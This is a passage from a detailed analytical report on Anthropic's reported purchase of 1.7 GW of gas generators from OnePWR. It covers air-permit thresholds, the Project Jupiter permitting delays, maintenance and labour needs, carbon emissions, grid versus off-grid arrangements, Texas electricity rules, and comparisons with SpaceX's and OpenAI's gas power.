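At the same rate, 1.7 GW would emit about 1,640 tons, more than six times the 250-ton major-source threshold. In Dallas or Houston, a plant of only 26 MW would reach the threshold there. The emission rate of Anthropic's generators is unknown, but it would have to be below about 0.015 grams per kilowatt-hour to keep the whole fleet under 250 tons on one site.

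Anthropic could also avoid the full review by accepting a limit on running time, but at 0.10 grams the engines could then produce only about 15 percent of their possible output over the year. That would be enough for backup generators but not for a data center's main supply. Another option is to divide the engines among seven sites, each with about 243 MW of capacity and 234 tons of NOx. This is feasible with small engines, but Anthropic would need seven campuses with gas, and regulators may count neighboring plants as one source.

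A full review does not stop a plant from being built, and it may not delay this one. The Clean Air Act requires a decision within a year of a complete application, although no national data exist on how long agencies actually take. OnePWR's generators are due between now and about the end of 2028. If Anthropic chooses its sites soon, it can seek permits while it waits for them. A permit covers particular equipment at a particular place, and a new site requires a new application, so Anthropic could lose much of the time it paid to save if it waits until the generators arrive to choose sites.

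Developers deal with these rules mainly by choosing the right state. Texas has standard permits for equipment that meets set emission limits, and it authorized one 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. That plant produced too little pollution to count as a major source, so large engine plants are unlikely to be approved as quickly. SpaceX's AI business put turbines for a Tennessee data center just across the border in Mississippi, which let them run for up to a year without an air permit, though opponents are challenging that in federal court. Federal rules can also exempt a portable reciprocating engine that stays on a site for less than 12 months, which could help Anthropic with a temporary supply but not with a permanent plant.

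These options make permits easier to get but restrict where Anthropic can build. A company that puts its generators in Texas because of the rules there depends on Texas keeping those rules.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, near the Texas border. Oracle is to rent it and supply the computing to OpenAI. The campus is designed for about 1.3 GW of IT capacity. Its developers have had trouble with both its dedicated gas supply and its power plant.

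On 17 November 2025, the developers applied for air permits for two separate gas plants, called East and West. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the West plant alone would have had 54 turbines with a capacity of about 1,677 MW, almost the same as Anthropic's reported order. The developers wanted to keep each plant just below the 250-ton threshold for full federal review. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, so they offered to accept a legal limit of 248.9 tons.

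The New Mexico Environment Department objected that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both limits to 245 tons, and the department announced that it intended to issue the permits. But the plan drew 7,155 public comments, and two state lawmakers from the area asked for a public hearing. Source NM, a local news outlet, reported that the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed to a hearing and postponed the decision, which had been due by 22 April 2026, for several months.

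On 27 April, the developers withdrew both applications and announced that they would use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead of turbines. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame, so it produces much less NOx. The new design would emit roughly 37 tons a year, about 92 percent less than the turbines.

Fuel cells solved the NOx problem, but the new plant would still need gas. KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) reports that the plant would rely on pipelines for that gas and could emit more greenhouse gases a year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), dated 2 July, urged the department to approve the revised application, stressing jobs and public revenue. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 October.

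Oracle objected to that date because an October hearing would leave the department's staff little time before their 23 November deadline for a decision. In a statement published by News From The States, an Oracle spokesperson accused opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging". New Energy Economy, an advocacy group among the opponents, considered the process unduly fast and petitioned the New Mexico Supreme Court over it, Salas reports in *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*.

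In late August, the court halted the permit proceeding while it considered the case. It also suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold*). On 1 September, the justices refused the developers' request to lift the stay on the permit. About two weeks later, they rejected two challenges to the project and let the permit process resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). By then the developers had lost more than three weeks, with a fixed deadline approaching.

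In October, state staff noticed that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in new modeling of the fuel-cell plant, according to emails described in Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). A doubled estimate can still be within the legal limit, so this did not necessarily threaten the permit, but it gave opponents something new to question. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that construction of the power plant had not begun by mid-October.

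By the end of October, the timetable was in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls it unrealistic and reports that neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on it. In early November, the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing. According to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), the developers had not sought more time before, and the finished buildings still had no power. It is unclear what the department did at the 23 November deadline, but the request for a delay makes a decision by then unlikely.

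Even with a permit on that date, the campus could not have started operating, because the pipeline was also late. Transwestern, the company building it, had a contract to start deliveries on 15 August 2026. By then it had no approved route and had laid no pipe. The day before, it had filed a new target of 1 February 2027. Federal regulators had approved none of 33 comparable pipelines as quickly as the plan required, so Holbrook and colleagues consider the new target too early. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW plant in mid-2028.

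Owning generators would not have solved either problem. Project Jupiter's developers had buildings, a tenant and a choice of equipment, but still could not produce electricity. They could replace turbines with fuel cells on a new application. Anthropic would find that switch harder because it has reportedly committed $3.4 billion to combustion generators. It would have to sell them, move them to another site or pay for two sets of equipment.

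Still, Jupiter is close to a worst case. New Mexico held up the project with a public hearing and a court case, and the campus needed federal approval for a new pipeline. In Texas, OpenAI and Oracle were about to start operations in September at an off-grid campus with over 500 gas engines. The difference suggests that the site matters at least as much as the generators. Nobody has reported where Anthropic's generators will go.

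### Keeping the engines running

Reciprocating engines need regular overhauls. Caterpillar's example schedule has a partial overhaul, covering the upper part of the engine, after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At 8,000 hours a year, that means a partial overhaul every two and a half years and a major one after ten. If Anthropic has about 380 engines, its mechanics would have to do about 150 partial overhauls a year, or about three a week. With 740 smaller engines, they would do nearly six a week.

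The work is routine, but Anthropic would need many people to do it, and none of OnePWR's staff came with the purchase. Latitude Media reports that power companies and contractors are getting more calls from data center developers who have damaged their gas turbines and don't know how to repair them. Jon Parella, who runs the battery company TerraFlow Energy, told the newsletter that mechanics who can maintain gas engines are hard to find. He sells an alternative to gas, but the reported failures support his claim. At a Virginia data center owned by Vantage, the on-site turbine plant failed in the summer of 2026, and the site ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours.

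Construction workers are scarce too. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the data center industry will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Engine plants need electricians and millwrights, who install heavy machinery, though they do not need boilermakers, a small and shrinking trade. The power plant therefore competes for workers with the data center it is meant to supply.

Assembling the electrical and mechanical parts of a data center in a factory can reduce the problem. The same firm estimates that this cuts on-site labor by about 63 percent. Anthropic can also hire others to run its generators. Some manufacturers, including Bloom Energy and Enchanted Rock, install or maintain much of their own equipment, and Caterpillar's dealers service its engines. Anthropic would then depend on another company, but an outside operator would probably run the plant better than an AI company could on its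 own.

The number of working sites is the best evidence that developers can overcome these problems. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. That is enough to show that the method works on a large scale, but it is small beside the 75 GW of binding orders the firm counts, even allowing for the difference between IT and nameplate capacity. Most of the industry's planned plants have yet to face the problems that stopped Project Jupiter, and the later ones will compete with the others for gas and labor.

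### Carbon dioxide and the climate criticism

Air permits for gas plants are mainly concerned with pollutants that harm local air, but the plants' largest emission by weight is carbon dioxide. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms. At full output for a year, 1.7 GW of generators would therefore emit:

129 million million Btu × 53 kg = about 6.8 million metric tons, or 7.5 million US tons

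At 75 percent of full output, the figure would be about 5.1 million metric tons. Neither estimate includes methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas, which leaks from wells and pipelines and passes through engines unburned in small amounts.

Project Jupiter's emissions provide a check on the estimate for Anthropic's engines. The project is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Scaled from Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW to the engines' 1.7 GW, that would be about 7.0 million tons, slightly less than the estimate. At full output, Anthropic's generators would therefore emit roughly one and a half times as much as Albuquerque.

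The net climate effect depends on what Anthropic would have used instead. If it had waited for a utility to build a gas plant to serve it, the emissions might have been similar. If the utility had supplied mostly wind, solar or nuclear power, they would have been much lower. Waiting would also have postponed any emissions. If the engines later become backup for a grid connection, they would emit far less than the full-output figure.

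In *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, published in TIME the day after the shares began trading, Worland (2026) criticizes Anthropic for relying on gas to expand while saying little about the climate implications. Latitude Media likewise found only a brief mention of clean energy in the filing, where Anthropic writes that such sources "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require".

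Emissions can become a business risk, even though Anthropic had no obvious need to present a climate policy in an S-1. Project Jupiter's greenhouse gas figures drew opposition from lawmakers and community groups even after the developers had cut NOx by about 92 percent. Fuel cells and better engine controls do little to address that opposition, and a company that wants several gigawatts of gas power will probably face the same objection.

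Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Worland. Its closest statement came in February 2026, more than seven months before the generator purchase, when it promised to try to address the environmental impact of its data centers. That promise was part of a wider pledge on electricity costs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). As reported, the pledge included nothing about emissions from Anthropic's own gas plants.

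## How much computing the generators could run, with and without the grid

If Anthropic secures the gas, permits and mechanics it needs, its 1.7 GW of generators could run about 1.1 GW of computers at a site with no grid connection. With a modest grid connection in place of spare engines, they could run about 1.3 GW. Both figures are estimates, because Anthropic has not published the plant's design or location. Both are less than a tenth of the computing Anthropic has under contract.

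### From generators to computers

The closest comparison is OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which according to Holbrook and colleagues has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each for 1.4 GW of IT capacity:

500 × 4.25 MW = 2,125 MW of nameplate capacity

2,125 MW ÷ 1,400 MW = 1.52 MW of nameplate capacity per MW of IT capacity

At that ratio, 1.7 GW of generators supports about 1,120 MW of computers. The comparison suits Anthropic's purchase because Caterpillar's gas engines come in similar sizes. The count of 500 engines is a minimum, so the true ratio may be slightly higher and the computing Anthropic could power slightly lower.

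The extra half megawatt covers spare engines and power that doesn't reach the computers. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate a site that runs mainly on its own plant by pairing 1,200 MW of generation with a data center that draws 1,000 MW, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 1.52 by 1.2 leaves about 1.27, which would be the allowance for cooling and electrical losses. The split is rough because the illustration doesn't describe a real plant.

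A simple probability calculation also gives a spare margin of about a fifth. In *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report from Troutman, a law firm that works on energy projects, the investor Peter Perri III puts the reliability of a gas plant at around 90 percent. If Anthropic had 400 engines of 4.25 MW and each worked 90 percent of the time, 360 would be working on average. If they failed independently, at least 340 engines, with a capacity of 1,445 MW, would be working about 99.9 percent of the time. Nameplate capacity would then be 1.18 times the dependable output. But the failures might not be independent, since a loss of gas pressure or a fault in the control system could stop many engines at once, however many spares there were.

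Two other projects give a range for the ratio of power capacity to IT capacity. Core Scientific's planned campus in Oklahoma has a ratio of 1.5, although it mixes grid and on-site power. Project Jupiter in New Mexico has 2.45 GW of planned fuel cells for 1.3 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.88. Fuel cells lose output as they age, which may explain some of the difference, so Jupiter's ratio is better for setting a cautious lower bound on how much computing the engines could run than for forecasting it.

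The table applies these ratios to the reported 1.7 GW and to the 1.2 GW that OnePWR advertised in February. All the results are estimates.

| Arrangement | Nameplate MW per MW of IT | IT capacity from 1.7 GW | IT capacity from 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-grid, at Project Jupiter's ratio | 1.88 | 0.9 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Off-grid, at Shackelford's ratio | 1.52 | 1.1 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Grid connection replaces the spare engines | 1.27 | 1.3 GW | 0.9 GW |

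### Four relationships with the grid

Holbrook and colleagues sort sites into four arrangements, according to what their grid connection can do:

- At a grid-supplied site, the public grid provides the power and the on-site generators are only for backup.
- At a grid-parallel site, the grid and the on-site generators can both supply the data center.
- At an export-only site, the generators supply the data center and can sell surplus power to the grid, but the data center can't buy power from it.
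- At an off-grid site, the generators supply everything and there is no working connection.

An export-only site still depends on the grid, even though it never buys electricity. Its generators run in step with every other generator on the network, and the network helps keep the site's supply steady. An off-grid site has to keep its supply steady without that help.

Grid-parallel sites vary the most. At one extreme, a data center that draws 1,000 MW might have only 250 MW of generators and buy the rest of its power from the grid. If Anthropic used its 1.7 GW in that proportion, the generators would contribute to sites drawing 6.8 GW. The grid would supply three quarters of that power, so it would be misleading to say that the generators ran all the computing.

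At the other extreme, the site has enough generators for its whole load and a grid connection as well. With a 250 MW connection, a 1,000 MW data center would have to cut at least 750 MW of its load or find another supply if the whole generating plant failed. A 1,000 MW connection would let the data center keep running but would probably take longer to get.

A site that uses bridge power usually starts off-grid and later switches to grid power. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the most popular plan, because large electricity systems are cheaper and more reliable than small ones. Haynes Strader of Skybox Datacenters, a Texas developer, told Troutman that his company prefers grid-connected campuses. Because the queue for grid connections is long, it now plans newer projects around on-site power and hopes to connect them later.

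### What a grid connection would add

Anthropic could run computers on these engines without the grid, but a fairly small connection would let it run more. At a ratio of 1.2, about 280 MW of the 1.7 GW would be spare capacity. If a 280 MW grid connection covered for engines that were out of service, Anthropic could use that spare capacity to run about 220 MW more computers. At the earlier estimate of $6 billion a year per gigawatt in revenue after compute costs, the extra computing would bring in about $1.3 billion a year.

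The site would then depend on the grid on ordinary days as well as in emergencies. If engines were available 90 percent of the time, an average of 170 MW would be out of service, and the grid would have to replace it. A 280 MW connection would also not protect the site from a pipeline failure, which could stop every engine.

The other benefit is reliability, which the industry measures in "nines". Two nines means power is available 99 percent of the time, or all but about 88 hours a year. Three nines means 99.9 percent, or all but about nine hours. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for two or three nines while off the grid and one more nine after connecting. Perri told Troutman that operators want five nines, or about five minutes of interruption a year, and that traditionally only the grid could provide it. But SemiAnalysis measured average US grid availability at about 99.93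 percent, or six hours of interruption a year, so on average the grid alone falls short of five nines.

AI companies may not need five nines. Microsoft designed a site in Atlanta for four nines and left out on-site generation and battery backup for its AI chips. Holbrook and colleagues see a clear trend toward less redundancy in the data center designs they track, including Anthropic's. The likely cost of an outage helps explain why. At $6 billion per gigawatt per year, an hour without power at a 1.1 GW site would cost Anthropic about $0.8 million. Going from two nines to three would prevent about 79 hours of outages a year, saving roughly $60 million. That estimate excludes interrupted training runs and annoyed customers, but it is small compared with the price of the generators.

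Reliability alone is therefore a weak reason for Anthropic to wait for the grid, but a reasonable one to connect later. The extra computing is a stronger reason to connect, provided the connection costs much less than the computing would earn.

### Frequency, faults and Colossus 1

The grid also keeps a site's electricity stable from one moment to the next. Alternating current in the United States cycles 60 times a second, and the generators spin in step with it. If demand jumps, the generators slow slightly and the frequency falls until they burn more fuel. The inertia of heavy spinning machines slows this fall. A large grid spreads the jump in demand across thousands of these machines, while an off-grid site has a few hundred engines to absorb it.

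AI training makes a data center's power use swing unusually sharply, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. At Colossus 1, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's xAI, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the swings set off twisting vibrations in the shafts that connect the gas turbines to their generators, which shortened the life of the shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that can absorb and release power almost instantly. The same swings might damage piston engines differently or less than they damage turbines, but any off-grid site that trains models has to smooth its load.

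The grid also provides fault current. When a short circuit occurs, a surge of current many times the normal level makes the circuit breaker open and isolate the fault. If the surge is too small, a conventional breaker may not open, and the fault can damage equipment or spread. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times, because their electronics limit the current.

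Unlike Project Jupiter's fuel cells, Anthropic's generators can trip breakers without much extra equipment, but they would still need other equipment to handle the rapid swings. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said in July 2026 that batteries at its data center clients average half the power capacity of the gas plant (Holbrook and colleagues). At that ratio, 1.7 GW of engines would need 850 MW of batteries. Some developers instead use flywheels or synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the system without burning fuel.

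The reported terms of the OnePWR deal mention none of this equipment. At SemiAnalysis's typical cost of $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, an off-grid plant for 1.1 GW of computers would cost about $5.6 billion, or $2.2 billion more than Anthropic reportedly paid. The difference is a reasonable first guess at what Anthropic still has to spend before the engines could run a site without the grid. The money would cover batteries and probably some of the gas supply and electrical equipment. Anthropic would need to spend less if it sent some of the engines to sites with grid connections.

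### The rules in Texas

Texas is the most likely location for at least some of the generators. OnePWR is in San Antonio, Anthropic's main off-grid campus is in the state, and permits for gas plants and pipelines are easier to get there than in most places. The state's electricity rules for a site differ greatly depending on whether it connects to the grid.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, applies to power users that need 75 MW or more. According to Troutman's summary, these users must tell the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, if they have backup generation that could meet at least half of their demand. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can require them to switch to that generation or reduce their load. The law also requires the state's utility commission to write rules that make these users contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid.

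Under these duties, a data center with no generators of its own might have to shut down computers during an emergency. A site with enough engines for its whole load could switch to them and keep working. Senate Bill 6 therefore makes Anthropic's generators more valuable at a grid-connected site.

A fully off-grid site avoids the connection process. Maura Yates, who runs the electricity services company Mothership Energy, told Troutman that uncertainty over the new rules was driving interest in off-grid power. ERCOT was implementing the law while projects were still moving through its queue, and Strader did not expect the results to be firm until about the end of 2026. That gives companies a reason to start off-grid now and decide about a connection once the rules are settled.

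ERCOT also has a framework for sites that want only a small grid connection, called a "withdrawal-limited private use network". A site with its own generators agrees to cap the power it takes from the grid, so ERCOT needs to reserve less transmission capacity for it. This would suit a site with 1.7 GW of engines and a 280 MW connection well. Liberty Energy and the developer PowerBridge have a similar plan for a 2 GW campus in West Texas. They intend to start with more than 300 MW of on-site generation in late 2027 and may add a grid connection of undecided size in 2028.

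Another Texas rule probably does not affect OnePWR's generators. It covers large users that move in beside a power plant already supplying the grid in September 2025, because diverting that plant's output leaves less for everyone else. OnePWR's generators were still on order or in storage, so they never supplied the grid and Anthropic would not be taking power away from it. State regulators had approved two arrangements covered by the rule by May 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. One pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant with a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. In both cases, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup when ERCOT orders it to, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

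### What 1.1 GW adds to Anthropic's computing

Anthropic has contracted for about 15 GW of computing, according to the latest totals, from October and November 2026. The Information published the original count in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), those deals came to 14.8 GW, and an anonymous source said that Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 GW earlier. The total could therefore be nearly 17 GW.

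Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Parekh puts it at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. OnePWR's generators should all be available by about the end of 2028, so the right comparison is with the 2028 figure, of which 1.1 GW of computing is about 7 percent. It would be 22 percent of the 2026 figure, but few if any of the generators will be running by then.

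The table lists the main supply arrangements whose sizes have been published, along with the chance that each includes OnePWR's machines. The amounts for Amazon and for Google and Broadcom come from Inter Capital, an investment firm. The rows cannot be added together because some measure computing capacity and others measure generators.

| Supply | Reported size | Could it include OnePWR's machines? |
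|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, over 10 years from 2026 | Unlikely |
| Google and Broadcom chips | About 3.5 GW, from 2027 | Possibly, as the power supply for some of the chips |
| Texas campus with Google's financial backing | Over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation | Possibly |
| Enchanted Rock engines | 300–500 MW of generation | No |

Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and from several smaller suppliers. One of them, Volta Infra in Norway, is to provide 133 MW of hydro-powered capacity under a six-year deal worth $10 billion, according to Forkast.

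Enchanted Rock builds its own 0.5 MW generators around a 21.9-liter engine, so its order must be separate from OnePWR's Caterpillar machines. Amazon normally runs its own data centers and arranges their power, so OnePWR's generators are unlikely to supply them. But the chips from Google and Broadcom need buildings and electricity, and OnePWR's generators could power some of those chips. In that case, the generators would help Anthropic use computing it had already contracted for and would not add to the 15 GW.

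The Texas campus is the hardest to judge, but its planned generation is about as likely as not to overlap with the OnePWR purchase. Holbrook and colleagues reported the campus's generation plans on 10 September, about two weeks before the purchase. The two could still overlap, because Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR and could already have meant it for this campus. Their sizes are also close, at over 1.5 GW and 1.7 GW, but that is weak evidence, and Anthropic has good reason to want generators for more than one campus.

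Anthropic has roughly 2.0 to 2.2 GW of on-site generation in these deals if the machines are for the Texas campus, and 3.5 to 3.7 GW if they are separate. *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by Better Data Center Project, a group that tracks the pollution from data centers, attributes about 2.5 GW of Anthropic's contracted power to on-site gas, roughly a quarter of the capacity the group could link to particular sites. The study also mentions the OnePWR purchase, but nobody has reported where those generators will go, so the estimate doesn't settle whether they are in addition to the ones in Texas.

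At Shackelford's ratio, even the highest total, 3.7 GW, would run only about 2.4 GW of computers, a sixth of Anthropic's contracted capacity. The rest would need power from utilities or from plants that other companies arrange, so Fortune's phrase "power autonomy" could describe a particular campus but not the company as a whole.

Using the grid would not free Anthropic from fossil fuels either. Better Data Center Project estimates that in 2028, 87 percent of the power for Anthropic's contracted US sites will come from gas and 11 percent from coal. The estimate assigns new demand to the plants most likely to raise their output to meet it. Using each region's average power mix instead would give a lower share for fossil fuels, but Anthropic would probably still depend on them, since utilities also rely on gas when they need more power quickly.

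### Anthropic Direct

Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic reserves data centers first and leases chips for them later. This helps explain why it would buy generators before anyone outside the company knows where they will go. According to Forlini, partners secure the land, power and buildings and then run the sites. Anthropic began signing these agreements around 30 September 2026, close to the date of the OnePWR deal.

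Buildings take longer to arrange than chips but cost much less. According to prices collected by 22V Research, recent deals for complete computing capacity with Nvidia's newest chips cost about $16 million per megawatt a year, while a powered shell, meaning a building with electricity but no computers, costs about $2 million. For 1.1 GW, that is $17.6 billion a year for complete capacity and $2.2 billion for the shells alone. Having shells gives Anthropic room to add chips if it underestimates its needs, and an empty shell costs it an eighth as much as a full data center if it overestimates them.

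Waiting also lets Anthropic choose better chips, because a finished building can take whichever chips Anthropic's suppliers have available. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), an analysis of the S-1, reports that Anthropic arranges its computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and building contracts last 20. The power supply could therefore outlast three or four generations of chips, which makes a mistake about power harder to correct than one about chips.

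Partners usually secure the power, so buying generators is a departure for Anthropic. Global Data Center Hub describes the company as renting its chips, buildings and power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, about a seventh of the generators' reported price.

Anthropic might install the generators at a partner's site, or sell them to the partner and pay to use them. It has already guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center partner's power purchase contract. Global Data Center Hub reports that Fluidstack develops and runs data centers for Anthropic, and the first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026. No source connects Fluidstack or that facility with OnePWR's machines.

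Anthropic Direct gives Anthropic more say over where it builds and which chips it uses, and reduces its reliance on cloud suppliers that compete with it. The phrase "AI autonomy" in Fortune's headline may refer to this kind of independence, which Anthropic can have even if its sites use power from a utility.

### The promise to protect electricity customers

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. The White House was then discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies, according to *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026).

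Data centers raise other customers' bills in two main ways. First, utilities build power lines and substations for them and spread the cost over everyone. Customers in seven states of PJM, a large grid region in the eastern United States, are paying $4.4 billion for transmission upgrades that served data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania. Second, the new demand pushes up the market price of electricity.

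Anthropic has pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that other customers would normally pay. It will also "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its needs. Where that generation is not yet running, Anthropic will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover its data centers' effect on electricity prices. It is investing in systems that reduce its power use when demand on the grid is highest.

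These commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work, which should include Anthropic Direct sites. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is exploring ways to address the effect on prices. As Anthropic moves more of its computing to Anthropic Direct, the commitments should cover more of it.

Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) criticizes the plan for giving few details. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, was more welcoming but wanted energy experts to judge whether it would work as promised. Anthropic made the commitment in a blog post and, according to Global Data Center Hub, repeats it to investors in its S-1.

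At an off-grid site, OnePWR's generators would prevent much of the harm that the pledge addresses. The site would need no grid upgrades, and its computers would not compete with households for the grid's electricity. The engines would also count as new generation in the ordinary sense, since they have never supplied anyone. A site that imposes no grid costs on other customers achieves the pledge's purpose, which is to keep them from paying for Anthropic's growth, though some critics might call it a way to avoid the pledge because Anthropic would owe utilities nothing.

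Even off-grid data centers can raise households' electricity bills, because they can drive up the price of gas and utilities can pass the increase on. One fleet of 1.7 GW would probably have little effect outside its own area, but the 110 GW of on-site projects in Cleanview's estimate could have a large one. Anthropic promises to cover "demand-driven price effects from our data centers", which could include higher gas prices, but the remedy it describes concerns electricity demand and applies where new generation is not yet online. On the most natural reading of that promise, Anthropic would owe nothing for raising the price of gas.

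How "net-new" the generators are is also debatable. OnePWR had already ordered them, and another buyer would probably have taken them otherwise, so the purchase affected who got the generators more than how many Caterpillar would build. But Anthropic was competing for them mostly with other data center developers, so the purchase probably did not take much generating capacity away from households.

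A site with both engines and a grid connection would test the pledge more thoroughly. Anthropic would have to pay for the connection, including any equipment the utility built only for rare emergencies. But it could reduce strain on the grid more than most data centers can, by running on its own engines whenever demand was high. If a 1.1 GW site normally drew all its power from the grid, switching to its engines would free about 1.4 GW for other customers. That would fulfill the pledge better than staying off-grid, as long as Anthropic paid the full cost of the connection.

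Outsiders will struggle to check any of this without figures for each site. Willison complained in February that the major AI companies refuse to fully quantify their energy use. To show it is keeping the pledge, Anthropic would need to publish how much power each data center uses, where it comes from and what the company has paid to utilities.

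## How SpaceX and OpenAI use gas power and what they say about it

SpaceX and OpenAI both use gas to power AI computers, but SpaceX owns its plants and OpenAI leaves them to its partners. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gets much of its computing through Oracle and the developers that build data centers for it.

Anthropic's purchase from OnePWR moves it toward SpaceX's approach. Anthropic is also one of SpaceX's biggest customers, so some of its computing already depends on gas plants that a competitor owns.

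### SpaceX's turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi

xAI began running gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, when few data centers made their own power. It used dozens of them, some without permits, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Many companies have since copied the idea, and by October 2026 Cleanview counted 4.9 GW of on-site gas in operation at US data centers and 15.8 GW under construction.

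The first Memphis turbines served Colossus 1 as bridge power, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

xAI split Colossus 2 between two states. The data center is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and the power plant is across the border in Southaven. An xAI affiliate bought the plant's site, a former Duke Energy site, in July 2025. Because the turbines are in Mississippi, that state handles their air permit instead of Shelby County, Tennessee, which handled the Colossus 1 turbines. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent plant at Southaven with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

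SpaceX probably intends gas to be the main power supply at Southaven for many years, since it would have little reason to seek a permanent permit for 1.2 GW if it expected grid power soon. In April, Fortune (2026) described the Colossus plant as off-grid. According to Electrek, xAI's permit applications show that its combined facilities could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is somewhat less than the 7.5 million tons estimated earlier for Anthropic's generators at full output.

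### What SpaceX has bought and what it plans

SpaceX disclosed its turbine purchases while preparing its own share offering in spring 2026. Gizmodo, citing the S-1, reports that SpaceX agreed on 30 April to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment from a company it did not name. The news summary site Particle News also reports earlier purchase agreements of about $805 million, which bring the total to the widely reported $2.8 billion.

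Neither account gives the capacity of these turbines. At the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly paid, $2.8 billion would buy 1.4 GW. SpaceX may have gotten more capacity, because Anthropic's price includes installation.

Musk also bought a power company. Business Report's *As AI power demand soars, Musk turns to natural gas*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as a manufacturer of gas and diesel turbines. The company is probably APR Energy, which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* says owns a fleet of trailer-mounted turbines with more than 1 GW of capacity. If so, "manufacturer" is misleading, because a manufacturer would have to build turbines before sending them to a site and might owe them to other customers, while a company with a fleet already has finished machines it can send.

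Musk paid an estimated $1 billion, or less than $1,000 per kilowatt, about half what Anthropic reportedly paid OnePWR. Used turbines should cost less than new engines with installation included, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic overpaid. But Musk's purchase, unlike Anthropic's, also included a working business.

SpaceX's plans are much larger than its known purchases. Business Report puts its data center power capacity at roughly 2 GW, rising to around 10 GW and possibly 15 GW by the end of 2027. Musk calls the strategy "Bring Your Own Power". Even the lower target would add about 8 GW, well over the 4.9 GW of on-site gas that Cleanview counted at all US data centers in October 2026. The $2.8 billion of turbines and APR's fleet would probably cover less than half of that increase. SpaceX could have placed other orders since its offering, and some of the power could come from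 the grid, but the target looks ambitious for a little over a year.

SpaceX tells investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, that it relies "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology" for its data centers. It says its growth depends on affordable gas, available turbines and regulations that allow large gas plants. SpaceX treats gas plants as a source of risk even though it has owned and run them for longer than almost any other AI company. Anthropic's S-1 contains similar warnings about fuel and equipment.

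Musk plans in the long term to put solar-powered data centers in space, according to Business Report. SpaceX concedes in its filing that doing this at scale would require far more AI chips than it can now get, so gas is likely to remain its main way to expand for some time.

### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over the Southaven plant. The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice represent the NAACP. According to Gizmodo, the NAACP alleges that the companies illegally ran 27 gas turbines without an air permit. Particle News reports that the NAACP is seeking injunctions, which could force SpaceX to shut down turbines.

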